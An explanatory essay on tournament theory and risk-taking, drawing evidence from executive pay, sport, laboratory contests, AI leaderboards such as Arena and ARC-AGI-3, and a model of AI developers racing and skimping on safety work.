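In *Tournament incentives, firm risk, and corporate policies*, Kini and Williams (2012) measured the prize as the gap between the chief executive's pay and that of the next layer of managers. Companies with larger gaps were riskier. They spent more on research and development relative to their size, concentrated on fewer businesses and borrowed more, but spent less on buildings and equipment. The relation between pay gaps and risk also held for financial companies examined separately.

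However, Lazear and Rosen's model predicts this relation between pay gaps and risk even if nobody can choose their risk. When luck matters more, the prize spread needs to be larger, so a board in a risky business may set a large pay gap because of the risk. Growth could also increase both, since a fast-growing company may be volatile and also pay a well-known chief executive heavily.

Chief executives can also compete for better jobs. In *Industry Tournament Incentives*, Coles, Li and Wang (2018) studied the gap between each chief executive's pay and that of the best-paid chief executives at similar companies. They used the second-highest pay in the industry to reduce the influence of unusually large payments. In their data from 1992 to 2005, the average chief executive earned $4.3 million and the average gap was $24.5 million.

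When the gap was one standard deviation (about $30 million) larger, the volatility of daily share returns was 0.4 percentage points higher the following year, an increase of about 13% on the average of 3%. Research spending and borrowing were also higher. As the tournament explanation predicts, the relation was stronger in industries where chief executives often change companies and for executives with a better chance of winning the prize.

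A board has little control over what other companies pay, so reverse causation is less of a problem than with the gap inside a company. Coles and colleagues also controlled for each executive's vega, delta and internal pay gap. To isolate changes in the prize, they used the pay of chief executives at nearby companies and total chief executive pay in the industry. Total industry pay is less convincing, because a technology boom, for instance, could raise both pay and volatility throughout an industry. Most companies promote their chief executive from within, so many executives may have little chance of winning the outside prize, although an offer from a rival company can still help them negotiate a raise.

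Other results are harder to fit with a general appetite for risk. Lonare, Nart and Tuncez, in *Industry Tournament Incentives and Corporate Hedging Policies* (2021), found that companies hedged more when the industry prize was larger. They suggest that hedging offsets some of the costs, such as more expensive loans, that come from the other risks executives take. For example, an executive may hedge against currency movements while investing heavily in a risky new product.

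Studies also disagree about whether large industry prizes make sudden falls in the share price more likely. Lonare and colleagues treat a higher risk of such crashes as one of the prizes' harmful effects. Chowdhury, Hodgson and Pathan, in *Do external labour market incentives constrain bad news hoarding?*, found that larger prizes made crashes less likely and discouraged executives from manipulating their accounts. Both cannot be right about the same companies and years, which is a reason to be careful with any single estimate based on pay gaps.

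### Executives paid relative to their peers

A pay gap shows the size of the prize but not who is ahead. It is much clearer who is ahead when a company bases its chief executive's pay on its performance relative to a group of peers, as some do. Hvide suggested that such contracts are less common than standard theory predicts because they encourage gambling.

*Rocking the boat* (Do, Zhang and Zuo, 2022) tested whether executives with these contracts respond to their interim rank. Companies whose chief executives were behind took more risk in the rest of the evaluation period than those whose chief executives were ahead. The difference was greater when less time remained and when winning mattered more to the executive.

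Both details fit the theory of a trailing competitor better than the simple comparison does. As with mutual funds, a difference between winners and losers could just reflect unusual risk returning to normal, but that return should not depend on how much an executive has to gain from winning.

Relative pay should also change the kind of risk that executives take, since a bet shared by every company in the industry can't move any of them far up the ranking. In *Relative versus Absolute Performance Evaluation and CEO Decision-Making*, Wruck and Wu examined companies that switched between relative pay and pay based on the company's own results. Companies moved further from their industry's usual financing, investment and operating policies after switching to relative pay, and closer to them after switching away from it. A general trend towards unusual strategies would not explain changes in both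 directions, but boards might switch contracts because they already plan to change strategy.

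## Evidence from sport and laboratory contests

Economists who study funds and companies have to infer risk from how much returns or share prices move, and they rarely see the safer choices a manager turned down. In sport, everyone can see the standings, the prizes and often the choice a competitor makes before luck decides the result. In a laboratory, researchers can also change the prizes or hide the standings and compare how similar people behave.

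### Announced weights in weightlifting

A weightlifter has six attempts, three in the snatch and three in the clean and jerk. The final score is the sum of the heaviest successful lift in each. Before each attempt, the athlete announces a weight, which cannot be lower than the previous one and must be at least 1 kg higher after a success. A heavier weight adds more to the score if the lift succeeds, but the athlete is more likely to fail. The announced weight is therefore a measure of risk that is set before the result is known.

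In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) used these announcements to study 3,763 athletes at the Olympic Games and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. The table shows averages from their data.

| Attempt | Snatch: weight | Snatch: success | Clean and jerk: weight | Clean and jerk: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 122.4 kg | 73% | 150.6 kg | 81% |
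| Second | 126.0 kg | 57% | 154.8 kg | 56% |
| Third | 128.0 kg | 40% | 156.8 kg | 32% |

Because so many attempts fail, the standings change a lot. An athlete's best and worst interim ranks in a single competition were 6.4 places apart on average, so Genakos and Pagliero could compare the same athlete at different ranks on the same day.

Athletes announced 0.4 kg more when they were in second place than when they were in first. The difference from first place was 0.7 kg in fourth and 0.9 kg in sixth, but only 0.6 kg in thirteenth, and it disappeared after seventeenth. These estimates may be biased, because an athlete's earlier announcements affect both their rank and their next announcement. After correcting for this, Genakos and Pagliero estimate a difference of at least 1.8 kg in sixth place, about half the usual increase from one attempt to the next.

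The largest differences in announced weight between neighbouring ranks were between first and second and between third and fourth. This fits the prize schedule, since the leader cannot move up and the athlete in fourth place is just outside the medals. Athletes with a close rival ahead and a distant one behind announced 1.2 kg more than those with close rivals on both sides, while athletes with a distant rival ahead and a close one behind announced 1.2 kg less.

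In the two-player model, the further behind a competitor is, the worse the gamble they will accept, but a gamble improves their chances very little if the gap is large. The weightlifters' behaviour fits the second point better. An athlete in tenth place who succeeded with the next lift would move up only 1.6 places on average and would still be far from a medal.

Genakos and Pagliero estimated that each extra kilogram lowered the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so an extra 1.8 kg lowered it by about 2 points. They did not calculate whether the extra risk won more medals. Suppose an athlete has already lifted 150 kg and has a 50% chance of lifting 153 kg. That attempt adds 1.5 kg to the score on average. An attempt at 154.8 kg would succeed about 48% of the time and add 2.3 kg on average, so it is the better choice for this athlete. It would be worse for an athlete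 with no successful lift yet, who risks finishing with no score. The 1.2-point figure is an average, and the chance of success probably falls faster near an athlete's limit.

Being in front affected success more than the choice of weight did. The same athlete was at least 10 percentage points more likely to lift a given weight when sixth than when first. Genakos and Pagliero suspect that pressure is the cause. Success rates were also 13 points lower at the Olympics and World Championships than at the less prestigious European Championships. Fatigue did not explain the effect of rank, but the size of that effect is uncertain because correcting for the link between earlier lifts and rank cut the estimate by more than half.

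### Three-point shots in basketball

A basketball team can take more risk by shooting from further away. A two-point shot that succeeds half the time is worth 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A three-point shot that succeeds 35% of the time has almost the same average, 1.05 points, but a standard deviation of 1.4.

Grund, Höcker and Zimmermann (2010), in *Risk Taking Behavior in Tournaments*, measured risk by the share of three-point shots in the 2007–08 National Basketball Association season. Teams that were behind attempted more of them. This was inefficient in the vast majority of cases and raised a team's chance of winning only when it was far behind. This may be partly because defenders can guard the three-point line more closely when they expect shots from there.

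Trailing teams also take more risk in football. Genakos and Pagliero cite Grund and Gürtler (2005), who found that losing teams were more likely to make a risky substitution.

### Pulling the goalie in ice hockey

An ice hockey team that is losing near the end of a game can replace its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker. This makes it more likely to score, but leaves its own goal empty. Asness and Brown (2018) estimated the effects in *Pulling the Goalie*, using data from the 2015–16 National Hockey League (NHL) season. With both goalkeepers on the ice, each team has a 0.65% chance of scoring in any ten seconds. When one team pulls its goalkeeper, its chance rises to 1.18% and its opponent's rises to 2.58%.

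Suppose a team is one goal behind with two minutes left. These rates imply the following chances for the next goal.

| | Goalie stays | Goalie comes off |
|---|---|---|
| Trailing team scores next | 7% | 12% |
| Leading team scores next | 7% | 25% |
| Nobody scores | 85% | 63% |

Pulling the goalie worsens the expected goal difference by about 0.14 goals, but it raises the chance of drawing level, and so of reaching overtime, from 7% to 12%. A team that loses by two goals gets no fewer league points than one that loses by one, so conceding more goals does it almost no harm.

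Asness and Brown calculated the best time to pull the goalie by working backwards from the end of the game in ten-second steps. A team one goal behind should do it with 5 minutes 40 seconds left. Before that, it still has a reasonable chance of scoring in normal play, and conceding a second goal would do real harm. A team two goals behind should pull its goalie with 11:40 left, and a team three behind with 17:50 left. This strategy gains a team nearly two points over an 82-game season compared with never pulling the goalie (a win earns two points). In 2015–16, 24 of the 30 teams finished closer than that to a neighbour in the standings.

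The best time to pull the goalie depends heavily on the scoring rates. It would be about two and a half minutes from the end if the team with the extra attacker scored 25% less often than Asness and Brown assumed, and one minute from the end if it scored almost 40% less often. Beaudoin and Swartz, who simulated games in more detail, recommended about three minutes for a visiting team.

The true rates may well be higher. Chance's *A Modification to Pull the Goalie that Takes the State of Play* gives different figures from Asness and Brown's analysis, 1.97% for the team with the extra attacker and 4.3% for its opponent. If a team pulls its goalie with 100 seconds left, the lower rates imply that it will score next about 10% of the time, and the higher rates about 15%. Hockey Graphs' *The State of Goalie Pulling in the NHL* (2020) supports the higher figure, reporting that teams that pulled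 their goalie when one goal down went on to draw level or win about 15% of the time. With the higher rates, Asness and Brown's method puts the best time to pull the goalie at about six minutes from the end.

NHL coaches take this gamble, but they take it late. From 2013 to 2020, teams trailing in the last two minutes pulled their goalie 98% of the time. *Data is influencing the strategy behind pulling goaltenders* (Yost, 2018) reports that coaches one goal down traditionally waited until about 70 seconds remained. Hockey Graphs found that the average pull moved only about 30 seconds earlier over those seven seasons. Lambert (2026), a former assistant coach, writes that analysts have since persuaded teams to act earlier, and that the right time is with two and a half minutes left. Goals scored into an empty net rose from 2.4% of all goals in 2005–06 to 7.0% early in the 2024–25 season, according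 to Daily Faceoff's *The rise of empty net goals is changing the NHL*.

Asness and Brown argue that coaches wait to pull the goalie because their careers depend on looking competent as well as on winning. A coach who pulls the goalie with ten minutes left and loses 5–0 will face harsh criticism, while one who waits until the last minute and loses 2–1 can say the team was unlucky.

Leaders may be too cautious as well. Lambert warns that players with a lead instinctively sit back, stop moving and let their opponents attack. In the two-player model, a leader can cut risk without lowering expected output, but in hockey, defending a lead may also make the team play worse.

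### What competitors know about one another

In *Peer Information and Risk-taking under Competitive and Non-competitive Pay Schemes*, Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin (2016) tested with 400 students at Florida State University what happens when competitors know nothing about their rivals. Sport can't be used to study this because players can always see the score.

In each round, a student saw 15 face-down cards, turned over between 5 and 15 of them, and guessed whether most of the 15 were red or green. A block of rounds ended when the student had turned over 100 cards. The score was the number of correct guesses minus wrong ones. Turning over fewer cards per round allowed more guesses but made each one less reliable, so Brookins and colleagues measured risk by the number of guesses.

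In the first block, everyone earned $1.50 per point. Some students then continued at that rate, while the others competed in groups of five. In each group, the top scorer earned $2.50 per point, the bottom scorer $0.50 and the rest $1.50. Pay depended on points as well as rank, so this was not a pure rank-order tournament. Between blocks, some groups learned how many cards the other members had turned over, some learned the other members' scores, some learned both and some neither.

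Students made about 13 guesses in the first block. The table shows how competitive pay changed the number of guesses in the second block, compared with students who had the same information but were paid a fixed rate.

| Information about the rest of the group | Effect of competitive pay on number of guesses |
|---|---|
| None | −1.1 |
| Cards turned over | +0.8 |
| Scores | +1.2 |
| Both | +1.0 |

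Brookins and colleagues found that competition made students more cautious when they knew nothing about their rivals, but the evidence is fairly weak because the effect was significant only at the 10% level. Students who knew something about their rivals took more risks under competition, and this increase was significant at the 5% level when the researchers combined the three groups.

Taking more risk made sense in this game, because always turning over five cards is the riskiest strategy but also gives the highest expected score, whether or not the student is competing. The differences in expected score were small, so few students could have learned this from experience. Those who competed without information may have been trying to avoid the low rate for last place.

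Among students who competed and saw only scores, each extra point behind the group's top scorer was associated with about 0.5 more guesses in the next block, and each extra point above the bottom scorer with about 0.4 more. Students therefore took more risk when they were further from first place and when they were safer from coming last. Neither distance mattered at the fixed rate. These estimates come from only 80 students.

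Brookins and colleagues found no sign that students copied the choices of others in their group. They also cite a 2014 experiment by Eriksen and Kvaløy in which more frequent feedback reduced risk-taking under ordinary pay but increased it in a contest.

### Rankings that carry no money

A ranking may affect behaviour even when pay does not depend on it. In *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) ran experiments with 432 students and 657 finance professionals who regularly made investment decisions.

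In the first experiment, 252 professionals divided money between a safe asset and a risky one over eight periods. One group was paid in line with their final wealth. A second group was paid the same way but also saw an anonymous ranking of the participants. A third saw the ranking and was paid according to it.

Professionals who were behind took significantly more risk when they could see the ranking, although the ranking had no effect on their pay. Tying their pay to the ranking changed the relation between rank and risk very little. Students who were behind took more risk only when the ranking affected their pay.

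The professionals may have been used to thinking about rank, or people who care about rank may be more likely to choose a career in finance. Stakes were also lower for the students. Kirchler and colleagues found the same effect of rankings among both men and women, and when they described the choice as an abstract lottery instead of an investment.

If a published ranking alone can make a trailing mutual fund manager take more risk, changing the manager's contract may not stop the extra risk-taking. But Lee and colleagues found that fund managers' behaviour depended on their contracts, so money still seems to matter outside the laboratory.

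Rank can also affect the skew of the gambles people choose. Brookins and colleagues describe an experiment by Dijk, Holmen and Kirchler (2014) in which leaders moved towards negatively skewed assets and trailing participants towards positively skewed ones, with or without competitive pay.

### Gambling when the best bet is zero

In most contests, it is hard to tell how much risk is too much. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, designed a contest in which taking any risk was a mistake. They had 192 students at the University of Stavanger play 15 rounds in groups of two or four. Each player started every round with 100 units of play money and could bet any part of it on a lottery with a 20% chance of paying four times the bet, or ten times in one version. Otherwise, the player lost the bet. The player with the most units at the end of the round won a cash prize, and a random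 draw settled ties.

If all four players bet nothing, each wins 25% of the time. If one of them bets instead, that player must win the lottery to beat the others, which happens 20% of the time. If the other three bet, a player who bets nothing wins whenever all three lose, which happens 51% of the time. Betting nothing is therefore the best strategy whatever the others do, even for someone who enjoys risk.

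| Contest | Average bet | Bets of zero | Bets of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, no feedback | 17.8 | 63% | 6% |
| Four players, no feedback | 36.7 | 28% | 12% |
| Four players, winner's total shown | 50.5 | 20% | 30% |
| Four players, winner's total shown, lottery pays ten times the bet | 52.1 | 18% | 25% |

Players bet more in the larger groups, and more still when they learned how many units the previous winner had. The larger lottery payout made no clear difference, which suggests that players were trying to win the contest and not just collect play money.

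The feedback players received, the winner's total, is a misleading guide to the best strategy. If four players all bet 50 units at the lower payout, at least one wins the lottery 59% of the time, and everyone then learns that the winner had 250 units. They don't see how many players made the same bet and lost. At that payout, players bet about 5 units more for every additional 100 units the previous winner had. When the previous winner had exactly 100, which meant the winner had bet nothing, players were more likely to bet nothing themselves.

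Some players learned to bet nothing. In the two-player contest, the share who did so rose from 35% in the first round to 75% in the last. But in the contests with feedback, players who never tried betting nothing raised their bets as the game went on.

Eriksen and Kvaløy suggest that people follow a rule of thumb that winners must take risks. Every version of their experiment included a rival, so some of the betting may have come from enjoyment of gambling, as in the stopping-game experiment. But enjoyment alone does not explain why showing the winner's total increased the bets.

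### When trailing competitors gamble

Weightlifters and hockey coaches both know exactly how far behind they are, but weightlifters respond straight away by attempting heavier weights, while coaches wait until the last minutes to pull the goalie. One difference is that every weightlifter has to announce some weight, so a slightly heavier one attracts little attention, whereas pulling the goalie is conspicuous and the coach takes the blame if it fails. Three-point shots, like weight announcements, are a normal part of the sport, and trailing basketball teams take too many of them.

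This evidence suggests that trailing competitors gamble when they can see their rank, when one good result could win them something, and when a failed gamble would leave them no worse off than an ordinary defeat. The last condition could also explain why fund managers who fear dismissal become cautious when they are behind. However, these comparisons are between very different contests, and none of the experiments varied how much blame a competitor would face.

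A larger prize does not always lead competitors to take more risk. Hockey Graphs found that teams within two points of a playoff place pulled their goalies no earlier than other teams, although they had more to gain from a draw. Gambling when behind can also reduce a competitor's chances, as it usually did for the basketball teams. The students in Stavanger bet heavily even though everyone started each round level.

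## AI leaderboards and the choice of which result to report

An AI developer can often discard a bad result, unlike a weightlifter, who cannot take back a failed attempt at a heavy weight. The developer may test several variants of a model in private and publish only the best score. Running several trials and reporting only the ones that went well is called selective disclosure.

### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

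Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that has ranked AI models by popular vote since 2023. A user types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer or declares a tie.

A simple percentage of wins would be misleading, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for estimating skill from paired contests, which gives more credit for beating a strong opponent. On Arena's scale, a model that scores d points more than its opponent should win with probability

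1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 20 points only 53%.

A high rank brings publicity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes Arena as having enormous influence over the media, the AI industry and academic research. It also notes how quickly the leader can change. A version of Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o took it on 20 November, and another version of Gemini took it back the next day.

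They don't estimate how many customers or how much investment a higher rank brings, the way Sirri and Tufano did for mutual funds, so it is unclear whether first place on Arena is worth much more than fifth. But even if each step up in rank were worth the same, a developer that can discard bad results would still have a convex payoff.

### Publishing the best of several variants

If a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200, their measured scores will differ by luck because each copy receives a limited number of votes. Against opponents of similar strength, and with no ties, the standard deviation of a measured score is roughly 347/√n points, where n is the number of votes, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes.

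The highest of 27 draws is, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean, so the highest-scoring copy will score about 1,222. If the developer publishes that score, the model will look 22 points better than it is. A copy that scores 1,180 does the developer almost no harm, because nobody else sees the result. With 3,000 votes per copy, the exaggeration falls to about 13 points.

In practice, a developer usually tests variants whose true scores differ. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and testing noise has a standard deviation of 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 22, and the best of them is about 45 points above the average. On average, about 36 of those points reflect a real advantage over a typical variant, and the other 9 are luck.

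If the developer releases that variant, users get the 36-point improvement, at least in the qualities that Arena's voters reward, and only the 9 points are misleading.

The ranking may still be a poor guide to which developer is generally better at building models. If a rival's variants are 20 points better on average but the rival tests only one, the first developer will usually rank higher. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because its developer can choose the best of several variants.

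The developer also gains from making its variants more different. If the standard deviation of their true scores doubled to 40 points, the best measured score would be about 82 points above the average instead of 45. A developer that cared only about its published score would accept this extra variety even if it lowered their average score by up to 37 points.

### The evidence on private testing

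Singh and colleagues analysed about two million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

To find private tests, researchers counted the unreleased models that appeared under anonymous labels in a sample of Arena contests from January to March 2025. Meta had 27, all in March, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Google had 10, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

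Singh and colleagues could not see how these variants had scored, so they ran two small trials of their own. In one, they entered the same Cohere model twice without telling Arena that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. The 17-point gap is well within what luck would produce, but it was enough to put one copy ahead of four models that outranked the other.

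In the other trial, they entered two variants of a larger model that had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. One scored 1,059 and the other 1,097, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is slightly more than twice its standard error, so the variants probably did differ in quality.

Their simulation is less informative about the size of the effect. In the main text, they report that testing 20 variants raises the best score by about 50 points, but in their summary of the same section they report about 100 points for just 10 variants. The first figure implies that the variants' measured scores have a standard deviation of about 27 points, and the second implies about 65. The actual standard deviation for Meta's variants is unknown.

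### Unequal access to data

Private testing also gives a developer data. When Arena sends users' questions to a model on the developer's own servers, the developer can keep the questions. Singh and colleagues report that the share of questions they collected rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

Arena also showed some companies' models much more often than others. On the busiest days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests, while Reka's highest figure was 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, received 29.7% between them.

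Old questions are useful partly because users repeat them. In the sample Cohere received, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025.

To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model that differed only in how much of their training data came from Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 500 difficult questions from Arena users. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

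| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena questions | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The Arena data more than doubled the win rate without improving general knowledge, but another AI model judged the answers. Singh and colleagues defend this method by noting that scores on these 500 questions have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's human rankings. That correlation comes from comparing existing models, and it might be lower for a model trained heavily on Arena data.

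Retiring models can also affect the rankings. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although Arena had officially listed only 47 as retired. Users' questions change over time. Questions in Russian, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that left early keeps a score based on the old mix of questions, and its old results still affect the scores of its former opponents. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through changed how the others ranked.

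### Arena's reply

Arena rejected most of these criticisms. It said its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as Arena had capacity for. Larger companies tested more because they built more models.

Arena also disputed the size of the advantage, arguing in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulated gain depended entirely on how much variation Singh and colleagues had assumed. Arena's own simulation used identical variants, so it measured only the effect of selecting on noise. With 50 variants and 3,000 votes, the best score was about 11 points too high. This figure is plausible, because the formula given earlier implies about 14 points without ties, and ties reduce the noise.

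This error shrinks as new votes arrive. If a score is 12 points too high after 3,000 votes, the error will fall on average to 6 points after 6,000 votes and to about 1 point after 30,000. But a model probably gets the most attention at launch, before most of these votes arrive.

Arena argued that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best variant. This is a good defence of choosing among variants that really differ, as long as users get the winning variant.

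The news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* describes how Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place in early April 2025. Users were confused because they thought it was worse than some models ranked below it. The technology site TechCrunch suggested that Meta had entered a slightly different version than the one it released, "optimized for conversationality". If so, more votes would not have solved the problem, because they would only have given a more precise rating of a model that users did not have.

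### The rules in 2026

Arena has since changed some of its rules. The table compares the main recommendations from Singh and colleagues with Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every private score | Arena gives private results only to the developer |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | No fixed limit, but Arena's capacity may restrict testing |
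| Show uncertain models more often, whoever made them | Usually equal chances, with more for new and leading models |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

If a model first appeared anonymously, Arena also marks its score as preliminary until enough users have voted on it after its release. Arena had originally planned to do this only when a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model during testing, but once Arena starts testing a public model, it publishes the score whatever the result.

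To prevent a repeat of the Maverick case, Arena requires a developer that wants a score before general release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the released version differs, Arena removes the model until it can test that version.

These rules make it harder to profit from a lucky score or to advertise a model that nobody can use. They still allow a developer to test many variants, publish the best result and keep the rest secret.

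### Did developers that were behind test more?

The available data do not show whether trailing AI developers take more risk, as the theory predicts. Meta's earlier models were no longer near the top when it tested its 27 variants, which fits the theory. But Google, which had held first place only a few months earlier, tested the next largest number that Singh and colleagues report. Academic laboratories tested none, possibly because they did not know that they could.

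Arena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI, both of which had reached first place that March. But at least four of Cohere's models were part of the experiments by Singh and colleagues, so these figures don't show how a trailing developer normally behaves either.

A three-month count also depends heavily on which companies were about to release a model. A better test would be to follow the same developers through many releases and see whether each tested more variants when it was further behind.

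Theory also gives less reason to expect leaders and trailing competitors to differ here than in sport. A hockey team with a one-goal lead keeps its goalkeeper on the ice because it would have to accept the result of a failed gamble. A leading AI developer can test a risky variant privately and, if it scores poorly, leave its existing model at the top. Private testing can therefore benefit both leaders and trailing developers. A developer gains most when a slightly higher score would move it past a rival, which can happen anywhere in the ranking.

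### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of setup

A developer can also get a higher score by changing how a test runs. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which an AI model has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score compares the number of moves the model needs with the number people need.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 test, now uses two setups, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard setup, every model has the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted setup, each model uses features its developer designed for it. For OpenAI's models, these features preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

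The choice of which result to report can change which model comes first. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports all but one of the scores below. The exception is the adapted score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which comes from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* does not label the setup, but the score is too high to be the standard result.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
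| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI's model leads on the adapted setup, and Anthropic's leads on the standard one. Google's model is far behind on the standard setup but almost level with Anthropic's on the adapted one.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for the adapted setup. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also deleted the oldest moves when the history became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, improved from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI uses the same settings in its own products.

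According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize responded that it excludes provider-specific settings from its official scores to keep the comparison fair. The standard setup is better for comparing models under identical conditions, but the adapted one is closer to what OpenAI's customers use.

Neither score is due to luck, so retesting the model would not remove the difference. Readers could be misled by comparing scores from different setups. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of an earlier model in the same series, gave the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%. On the standard setup, the model scored 62.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the standard setup, so a reader who compared 99.9% with 7.8% would see an improvement of 92 percentage points, when the improvement on the standard setup was 55 points.

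The 99.9% was also the best of six results on the adapted setup, one for each level of reasoning effort. The other five ranged from 96.7% to 98.6%, so the choice of effort level mattered much less than the choice of setup. On the standard setup, the six scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

Readers could check this comparison. ARC Prize published both headline scores on the day GPT-6 Astra launched, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, along with the results for every effort level. It has also promised to label and report both setups clearly in future. Developers can still advertise their best score, but this reporting prevents them from hiding the others.

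### Hidden test sets

Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests, limits the benefit of repeated tries in another way. During a typical contest, entrants submit many times and see their scores on one part of the test data, but a different part, hidden from them, determines the final ranking.

Suppose an entrant submits 27 equally good programs and picks the one with the highest visible score. That program's luck on the visible data does not carry over to the hidden data, so scoring it on the hidden data reduces the expected exaggeration from two standard deviations to zero. In the earlier example with variants of different quality, the chosen one would keep its 36-point advantage in quality and lose the 9 points that came from luck. Votes cast after a model's release can also remove the exaggeration on Arena, if Arena ignores the votes that the developer used to choose the variant.

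The visible scores can still mislead entrants, because someone who keeps every small change that raises the score will gradually fit their model to chance patterns in the visible data. In 2015 the computer scientists Blum and Hardt proposed a rule called the Ladder to prevent this. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one, so entrants can't build on small improvements that came from luck.

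Hiding all scores until the end would be simpler but might discourage useful work. Lemus and Marshall (2021) studied Kaggle contests and concluded that showing a leaderboard improved results on average, although it could lead some entrants to give up.

ARC Prize runs annual contests on Kaggle for the ARC-AGI tests. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it reports record scores only on tasks it has not made public, to reduce the risk that developers have tuned their systems to the tasks or that they have leaked into training data. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams made 98,208 submissions across two contests in 2026, almost 12 per team.

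A hidden test set removes the luck from each team's choice among its own submissions, but not from the comparison between teams. With thousands of entrants, the winner was probably lucky on the hidden tasks too. But luck cannot explain much of the progress between years. The winning score on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

### No final whistle

Arena has no closing date, so a developer that is behind can wait for its next model and never has to gamble on a last chance. The leader also has no final date to hold out for, and a rival may release something better the following week. In November 2024, ChatGPT-4o held first place for only a day.

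Developers can also enter again after a poor result, which makes failure less harmful but gives them less reason to risk everything on one release. A bad public release can still do more damage than a bad private test, because people will use the model and remember that it was poor.

Customers care about more than rank. They can try a model on their own work and consider its price, and they may switch if it disappoints them. The users who doubted Maverick's second place had tried the model themselves. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that users were still finding faults in GPT-6.2 Astra after it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. A developer that sacrifices general quality for a better leaderboard score may therefore lose customers despite the publicity.

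## Do AI developers who are behind take more risk?

AI developers also compete to build the most capable model, and a mistake there can have far worse consequences than a poor leaderboard score. A developer that is behind can bet on an untried training method. It can also save time by cutting back on safety work, such as testing whether a model deceives its users or helps with cyberattacks. People call both risk-taking, but they affect the race in different ways.

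### Gambling and cutting corners

Suppose one developer expects to reach the next milestone three months before its only rival, and both finishing dates have a spread of three months. As with the two vice-presidents, the trailing developer finishes first 24% of the time, or 38% if it switches to an untried method that triples the spread without changing its expected date.

Tournament theory predicts that the trailing developer, but not the leader, will take this gamble. If the gamble fails, the trailing developer falls further behind, and its investors bear most of the loss.

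Suppose the trailing developer keeps its usual method but skips two months of safety work. It will finish earlier, and its finishing date will be no less predictable than before.

| Who skips two months of safety work | Chance that the trailing developer finishes first |
|---|---|
| Neither | 24% |
| Only the trailing developer | 41% |
| Only the leader | 12% |
| Both | 24% |

Cutting corners raises the trailing developer's chance of winning by 17 percentage points and the leader's by 12. The trailing developer gains more because cutting corners brings the race closer to level, where each month has more effect on who wins. If both cut corners, neither improves its chances and both models are less safe. Much of the possible harm would fall on people outside the two companies, just as lenders bear part of the loss when an indebted company gambles.

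The two kinds of risk overlap a little, since a serious accident would also set back the developer that caused it. But a theory about variance cannot predict how much safety work developers will skip. Predicting that requires a model of a race in which precautions slow developers down.

### "Racing to the Precipice"

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman proposed a simple model of a race to build AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of n teams has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

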